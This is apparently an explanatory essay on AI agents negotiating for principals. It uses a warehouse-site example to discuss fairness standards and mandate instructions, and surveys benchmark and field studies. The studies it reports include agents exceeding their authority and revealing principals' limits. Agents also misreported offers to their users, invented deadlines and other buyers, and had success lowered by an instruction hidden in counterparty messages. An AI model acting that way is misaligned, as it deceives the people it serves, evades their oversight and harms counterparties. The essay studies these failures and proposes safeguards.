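| Loss if A disapproves | Chance of approval needed to justify signing | Average value of signing if that chance is 80% |
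|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 75% | 0.4 |
| 18 | 90% | −2.0 |

The table shows when signing would be a good bet, but that doesn't give the agent authority to sign. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an older summary of the law, allowed an agent who could not reach the principal to do what it reasonably believed necessary to prevent substantial loss, if something unforeseen had happened. Perishable cargo is an obvious example. A's agent would have trouble using this rule. Without the deal, A carries on as before, so missing a gain of 2 isn't clearly a loss, and a deadline from B was foreseeable.

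The agent should therefore look for an alternative to signing now or losing the offer. It can ask B for another day, or sign on condition that A confirms within a week. If A can cancel without penalty, the contract is worth 1.6 on average to A, no matter how much A would have lost from an unwanted deal. B may want something in return for waiting, and the agent would need authority to give that too. If B refuses any delay, and A has never said or done anything that suggests it would accept Y, the agent should let the offer lapse.

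### When the counterpart's standard is too generous

Now suppose the firms' views are reversed. A's owner believes bargains should favor the worse-off side and thinks site Y, at (2, 2), is fair. B believes bargains should maximize total gain, so it offers site X, which is worth 4 to A, twice what A's owner thinks she should have.

If a standard is only a term, the agent should accept without misgivings. B made the offer freely and by its own principles, so it is hard to say that anyone has wronged it. An agent that refused X out of its own scruples would leave its principal 2 worse off and impose a view that neither firm had asked it to apply.

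But the owner's standard may be a limit on what she is willing to take from others, in which case she doesn't want the extra 2 at B's expense. The agent can't know until it asks. The rules for lawyers also support asking, since they leave concern for third persons largely to the client, and Rule 2.1 allows the lawyer to raise moral considerations when giving advice. The agent can tell the owner that B is offering X, that X would give B 1 instead of 2, and that B considers this fair. In light of the delegation experiments, an agent that takes the 4 without telling her may be sparing her a decision that she ought to make.

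Asking the owner is also less disruptive here than in the earlier cases. If the owner is away, the agent can sign for X with a right to switch to Y within a month. B would gain from the switch, so it has no financial reason to refuse that term.

A surprisingly generous offer also raises the question of whether B's agent has the authority to make it. B's agent may have adopted the total-gain standard without asking B. If A's agent has good reason to suspect this, it should ask B directly to confirm the offer. Otherwise B might later contest the contract, and A could lose a warehouse it had started to build.

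### Writing the standard into the mandate

A can prevent most of these problems with a page of instructions. For the original dispute, in which A favors the greatest total gain, the page would cover:

- **The opening position.** Propose site X, and explain that it produces the greatest total gain.
- **The status of the standard.** Treat the total as a reason for proposals, and do not refuse a deal merely because another site would produce more.
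- **Permitted concessions.** Accept the coin toss if B refuses X. Accept site Y only if B refuses the toss as well.
- **Permitted refusals.** Do not risk breakdown to influence later counterparts unless A has approved the policy and the amount it may cost.
- **Wording.** Agree to a site, and make no promise about how A will choose later ones.
- **Unexpected generosity.** Report any offer that gives B less than a quarter of the total gain before accepting it.
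- **Absence.** If nobody at A answers within a day, sign only with a right to cancel.
- **Expiry.** Stop negotiating after 30 days unless A renews the mandate.

The quarter in the sixth instruction is arbitrary, and A could choose another figure. With this one, the agent has to report even B's acceptance of site X, which gives B a fifth of the total. A should keep the third instruction private, since B would go straight to Y if it knew the order of concessions. The fifth instruction can be public. If B knows that A's agent has no power to promise later sites, B can't reasonably rely on such a promise if the agent makes one by mistake.

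## How AI agents behave when they bargain for someone

Instructions protect A only if A's agent can follow them. The agent has to notice when a concession needs approval, report B's offers accurately, and concede no more than it must. Researchers have tested language models on each of these skills, mostly in price disputes where neither side defends a principle.

### Staying within a mandate

The most detailed test is Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark with three zones of acceptable terms. It has 252 situations, such as refund disputes, hospital bills and sales between individuals. Each appears with seven counterparty tactics, which makes 1,764 scenarios. A model has ten turns to reach a deal within its mandate, or to walk away if no such deal exists. It achieves "faithful success" if it does this without accepting terms below its principal's limit, exceeding its authority or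 revealing confidential information.

Liu ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios. Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. The models reached 13,755 agreements, 48% of which breached at least one duty. That share was 18% for the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and 96% for the worst on this measure.

For A, the most worrying failure would be an agent that accepts site Y without asking when its mandate requires it to. The models committed authority breaches, which include this failure and sharing a protected document without approval, in 2% to 23% of episodes. They also had trouble with changing instructions. When the principal raised the limit partway through, 13% of later agreements met only the old limit.

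All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. In one episode, an internet provider offered a customer a credit of $140. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, bargaining for the customer, asked for $165 but added that she would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145, which was her limit. They settled at $145. A's agent would make the same mistake if it asked for X and mentioned that A would accept anything worth 1.5.

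Liu also tested simple rule-based agents for comparison. The careful one shares useful evidence, reveals nothing confidential, asks before accepting in the middle zone, and appeals to a higher level when told an offer is final.

| Agent | Reached a deal | Faithful success | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 82% | 92% | 70% |
| Never concedes | 3% | 13% | 2% |
| Concedes in 10% steps | 10% | 15% | 7% |
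| Concedes in 30% steps | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| Accepts the first offer | 100% | 0% | −148% |
| Best language model | 82% | 75% | 32% |

A negative share means the agent did worse on average than its principal's limit. The best language model reached as many deals as the careful agent but obtained less than half as much of the available gain, so staying within a mandate does not show that an agent bargains well.

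### What the scripted counterparty decides

Some of these results follow from how Liu wrote the counterparty. It has a cap on what it will concede, moves toward that cap by a fixed fraction each time the agent refuses or makes a counteroffer, and accepts any proposal within the cap. The cap rises if the agent shares relevant evidence or successfully appeals to a higher level. From the fifth turn on, the counterparty leaves if the agent twice in a row demands far more than the counterparty could accept.

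The counterparty walked away from the rule-based agent that never concedes in 97% of scenarios, and most of the agent's successes came in scenarios where walking away was correct. This is weak evidence against holding out for site X, because the agent demanded terms that the counterparty could not accept, whereas B can accept X and gain 1. The benchmark also treats each negotiation separately, so a refusal can't influence later counterparts, which defenders of firmness claim is its main benefit.

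The two agents that conceded in fixed steps did about as badly, because they never shared evidence or appealed. Agents score well on the benchmark mostly by finding the right receipt or supervisor, and the warehouse dispute has no equivalent of either.

The cases where models exceeded their authority are better evidence, since no script made them accept without asking. But Liu turned off extended reasoning where it was optional, and tested no leading proprietary models and none larger than 120 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do much better.

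In one of the seven tactics, which is loosely related to fairness, the counterparty invents a law or company policy that limits what it can pay, while conceding at the same rate as a cooperative counterparty. Neither this tactic nor false urgency had a measurable effect on faithful success, but an instruction hidden in the counterparty's message lowered it by 12 percentage points. Faithful success does not measure how much an agent concedes within its mandate, so the invented rule may still have led the models to concede more without exceeding their mandates.

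A's software could enforce some of the limits. Liu tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a code guard that checks binding steps. The guard removed nearly all unauthorized agreements, but it did not stop the model from revealing secrets because it did not read messages. Such a guard could block an unapproved acceptance of Y but could miss a written promise to use B's standard at every later site.

### Conceding where people hold out

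In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three took turns proposing trades of colored chips. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other color. The 216 human participants could earn their gains in real money. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played from the same starting positions, as did programs that estimated the other players' values and made the offer with the highest expected payoff.

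With three colors, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible total gain, the language models up to 62%, and the specialized programs up to 80%. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People proposed exchanges that looked fair, but other players often turned them down. GPT-4o made more generous offers, which the other players, also GPT-4o, usually accepted.

This is evidence that a model may yield even when no one has defended a standard. It does not show what a model loses by yielding, because the researchers never had different types of player bargain with each other. A model that made generous offers was dealing with copies of itself, which made generous offers too. The specialized programs might have accepted such offers without making any in return. Both language models date from May 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

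A field pilot measured how much money weak bargaining costs. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude briefly interviewed each of 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them for a week without consulting them. In the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

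Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated the deals Opus made at 4.05 on average and those Haiku made at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got from Haiku. A firm that lets its agent make concessions may therefore not realize when the agent concedes too much, particularly if the firm sees only the signed contract.

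### How the choice of model affects who gives way

Large differences also appear between models of similar ability. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over the quantity and payment in supply contracts. Only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. Over 9,840 negotiations, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium used as a benchmark.

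When two of a company's models bargained with each other, the buyer's average share of the gains was:

- 40% with OpenAI's models
- 50% with Google's
- 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models

A more capable model did not always get a larger share when it bargained with another company's model. Qwen's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. If the delivery firms used different models, A could end up with Y more often because of its choice of vendor, even if neither firm had mentioned fairness.

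Ability mattered more for avoiding serious mistakes. The weakest models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the most capable models. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models. In the warehouse case, such a check would catch a site worth less than 0 to A, but not an unnecessary concession from X to Y.

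### What makes an agent firmer

Telling an agent to be tough seems to have little effect by itself. In Project Deal, one participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to his coworkers. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for this, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay significantly less either.

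Liang and Xu found a much stronger effect from a different kind of instruction. They gave each agent a patience figure, which determined how quickly a deal lost value with delay, and told both sides the figures. Among the factors they varied, patience accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A firm can give its agent a patience figure that differs from what the firm itself loses by waiting.

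The two results are compatible. An agent can work out what to do in a particular round from an asking price or a patience figure, but not from "negotiate hard". Both agents in the supply experiment also knew the patience figures, which fits Schelling's point that a commitment works only if the other side can see it. A's instruction to propose the coin toss before accepting Y is similarly specific, although A would want to keep it private.

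Firmness may also mean less to people when it comes from a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that a machine's rejection of an unfair offer lacks social meaning, because people generally see enforcing norms as a job for moral agents. If that is right, a human negotiator at B might treat A's refusal of Y as a software setting and learn nothing about what A considers fair.

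### Consulting the principal

An agent that can consult its principal bargains harder. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* compared 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games played by eight models, including two from the GPT-5.6 family and two from the Claude family. In some runs, the agent had only a written description of its principal's preferences. In others, it could ask the principal questions, and the principal had to approve the final deal. Another language model played the principal.

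| What the user did | Change in the user's payoff |
|---|---|
| Answered questions throughout | +13.7% |
| Answered questions only before the talks | +7.0% |
| Sent only neutral messages, such as leaving it to the agent | −0.3% |

Users' presence alone made no difference to payoffs, so the improvement came from what they told their agents. It was largest in games over a single price or sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Payoffs did not change significantly in two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods. In those games, an agent also has to find trades that benefit both sides, and extra firmness doesn't help with that.

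Having a user present also made agents behave worse. Misconduct toward the counterparty, such as inventing other buyers, roughly doubled. Agents behaved badly toward their own users in 14.3% of games. One reported a $48 offer as $52. Another told its user it would finalize the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, although the game had no time limit. These problems persisted when the user sent only neutral messages and were unrelated to how well the agent did.

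Requiring A's approval for site Y protects A less if the agent misreports the negotiation. If the agent tells A that B refused a coin toss when the agent never proposed one, A will approve a concession it didn't need to make. A should be able to see B's messages, or at least automatically receive a copy of the current offer with the agent's summary.

Consultation matters partly because agents start with little information. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude about their tastes in a five-minute chat. Their agents then traded the books. Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each participant's ranking with their agent's. The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew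 too little about the people they represented.

An agent probably would not learn from a similar chat about the warehouse whether A would give up its view of fairness to save a deal. People can usually say which novels they like, but a manager may never have considered which fairness standard the firm should use.

### How models compromise

In one Project Deal negotiation, a seller's agent offered an old folding bicycle for about $75, and the buyer's agent offered to "meet in the middle at $55". The seller's agent then proposed splitting the difference between those two figures, and they settled at $65. Neither agent asked whether the halfway point was fair. A habit of splitting the difference rewards extreme opening offers. In another run with the same buyer and seller, in which Haiku represented the seller, the bicycle sold for $38.

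In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied compromise over many rounds. Players chose among nine foraging locations, and the farther ones offered more food but a greater risk from predators. They played alone first and then in pairs, where each member picked a location and the pair went to the midpoint. The researchers gave 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B different attitudes to risk and compared them with 764 people.

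In both groups, partners moved toward each other. The way they did so differed:

- Among people, the bolder partner moved more. Among the models, the cautious one did.
- People adjusted more when they were far from their partner, while the models responded only weakly to the distance.
- People responded to their partner's latest move. The models showed no detectable response to it.

So two agents can end up in the middle even if neither is responding to the other's concessions. That would be a problem for Yudkowsky's descending lists, where each side has to check that the other is also conceding. An agent that moves toward its counterpart's position regardless of what the counterpart does would keep conceding after the counterpart had stopped. However, the finding comes from a single model, and the partners differed over risk rather than fairness.

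Formal compromise procedures also depend on how agents respond to incentives. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a sealed-bid auction in which bidding what the item is worth is always the best strategy. One model bid that amount in all 30 trials and another in only one. The theorems about meta-bargaining predict what rational players will propose, but a language model may propose something else.

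A neutral model can help after two parties reach a deal. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, pairs that reached a deal then spoke separately and confidentially to GPT-4.1. The model proposed a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted, as they did in 65 of 75 pairs. On seven-point scales, people in this group rated the fairness of their final agreement at 5.55 on average, compared with 4.84 among those without this help, and were also more satisfied with it.

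The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms the negotiators had overlooked, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer, so it improved deals without having to decide how to divide the gains. Yang and Nyarko point out that the interview and the promise of a "win-win" offer may themselves have raised the ratings. They did not measure whether the new terms had any practical value.

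The method resembles a safe Pareto improvement, since each side can keep the deal it already has. A neutral model might find the delivery firms a better loading schedule after the firms agree on site Y. The model would not help them choose between X and Y, because each side would reject the other's site as a replacement for its own.

### Agreeableness or judgment

None of these experiments shows a model yielding because it found the other side's standard reasonable. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest but do not test a simpler explanation for premature concessions. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. The resulting habit of agreeing with users could extend to counterparts.

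Another possibility is that models learn to bargain fairly from human writing, before developers train them to be helpful. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites research that traces fairness in language-model bargaining to this earlier stage. It also cites an older experiment in which further training to maximize the agent's own reward made outcomes less even. An agent could therefore make generous offers without any tendency to please, because people's descriptions of bargaining contain many equal splits.

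Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, found signs that models have a built-in tendency toward moderate splits, which instructions did not fully override. They told models to be greedy, fair or selfless when dividing $10. The models nearly always chose a strategy that matched their instructions, but the greedy and selfless ones divided the money less extremely than expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences softens extreme behavior. The selfless models gave away less than expected, so a general tendency to please the counterpart does not explain the results well.

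Why an agent yields matters to A because it affects how much the agent might concede. An agent that yields to B's standard after considering it will accept site Y but should refuse site Z, which is worth 0.5 to A and 2.2 to B and which no impartial standard recommends. An agent that yields out of habit may accept either site if B presses long enough. A could safely let the first agent concede on fairness but would need to set a fixed minimum for the second.

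An agent's own explanation won't establish why it yielded. When Okada and colleagues asked their agents to divide responsibility for each outcome, the answers were largely unrelated to how much the agents compromised. An agent that gives in out of habit can still argue well for the worse-off side afterwards.

### An experiment that would test both

No published experiment appears to test whether a language model can infer a counterpart's fairness standard and then decide whether to conform to it. The 2021 agents that switched between standards followed a fixed procedure and did not use language. Yadav and colleagues came closest, since some of their models had to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. But the players were dividing $10, a symmetric problem in which every impartial standard recommends an equal split, so a greedy player had no competing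 standard to defend.

A researcher could first show the model how a scripted counterpart in B's position chooses between the two warehouse sites and between the two returns depots.

| What the counterpart follows | Warehouse: (4, 1) or (2, 2) | Depot: (1, 4) or (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total gain | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Most for the worse-off side | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Its own payoff | (2, 2) | (1, 4) |

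An egalitarian and a selfish counterpart both choose Y in the warehouse case, so that choice alone doesn't reveal which type the counterpart is. The choice in the depot case does, because only the egalitarian gives up 2 there. The model would then predict the counterpart's choices in several new cases to test whether it had inferred the right standard.

The researcher would have to tell the model what each site is worth to both sides. Otherwise the model might mistake a disagreement about facts for one about fairness. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that two agents that both follow an equal-gains rule can fail to trade if they estimate the value of the goods differently. Suppose A's agent also favored the worse-off side but thought that X was worth 2.5 to B. It would choose X, B would choose Y, and each might conclude that the other had a different standard.

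In the main test, the counterpart demands Y in a new warehouse negotiation. The egalitarian and selfish counterparts use the same words, and the model learns that either would give way 60% of the time if the model insisted on X. Insisting gives A an average payoff of 2.4, compared with 2 for yielding. Under the mandate, the agent may give up as much as 0.5 of A's expected payoff for fairness, so it may yield even though yielding lowers that payoff by 0.4.

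If the model yields more often to the egalitarian counterpart than to the selfish one, it is responding to the standard, because the demand, the wording and the chance of success are the same in both cases. If it correctly identifies both counterparts but yields to them equally often, its inference isn't affecting its decision. That would match the gap between inference and bargaining in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. About 100 runs for each counterpart would give a good chance of detecting a difference between yielding 60% and 40% of the time.

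Further changes to the negotiation would help separate habit from judgment:

| Change | If the agent yields out of habit | If it yields to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| B demands site Z and calls it fair | accepts Z about as readily as Y | refuses Z |
| B repeats its demand and complains, but gives no new reason | yields more often | yields no more often |
| A late survey cuts Y's worth to A to 0.8 | still accepts Y | says that B's standard now selects X |
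| B next demands the depot worth (1, 4) | accepts | asks for (2, 2), as B's standard requires |

The researcher could also run the same tests on one model before and after its developer trained it on human preferences. If the training made the model more willing to accept Z and more responsive to complaints, but no better at distinguishing the egalitarian counterpart from the selfish one, agreeableness would be the more likely cause.
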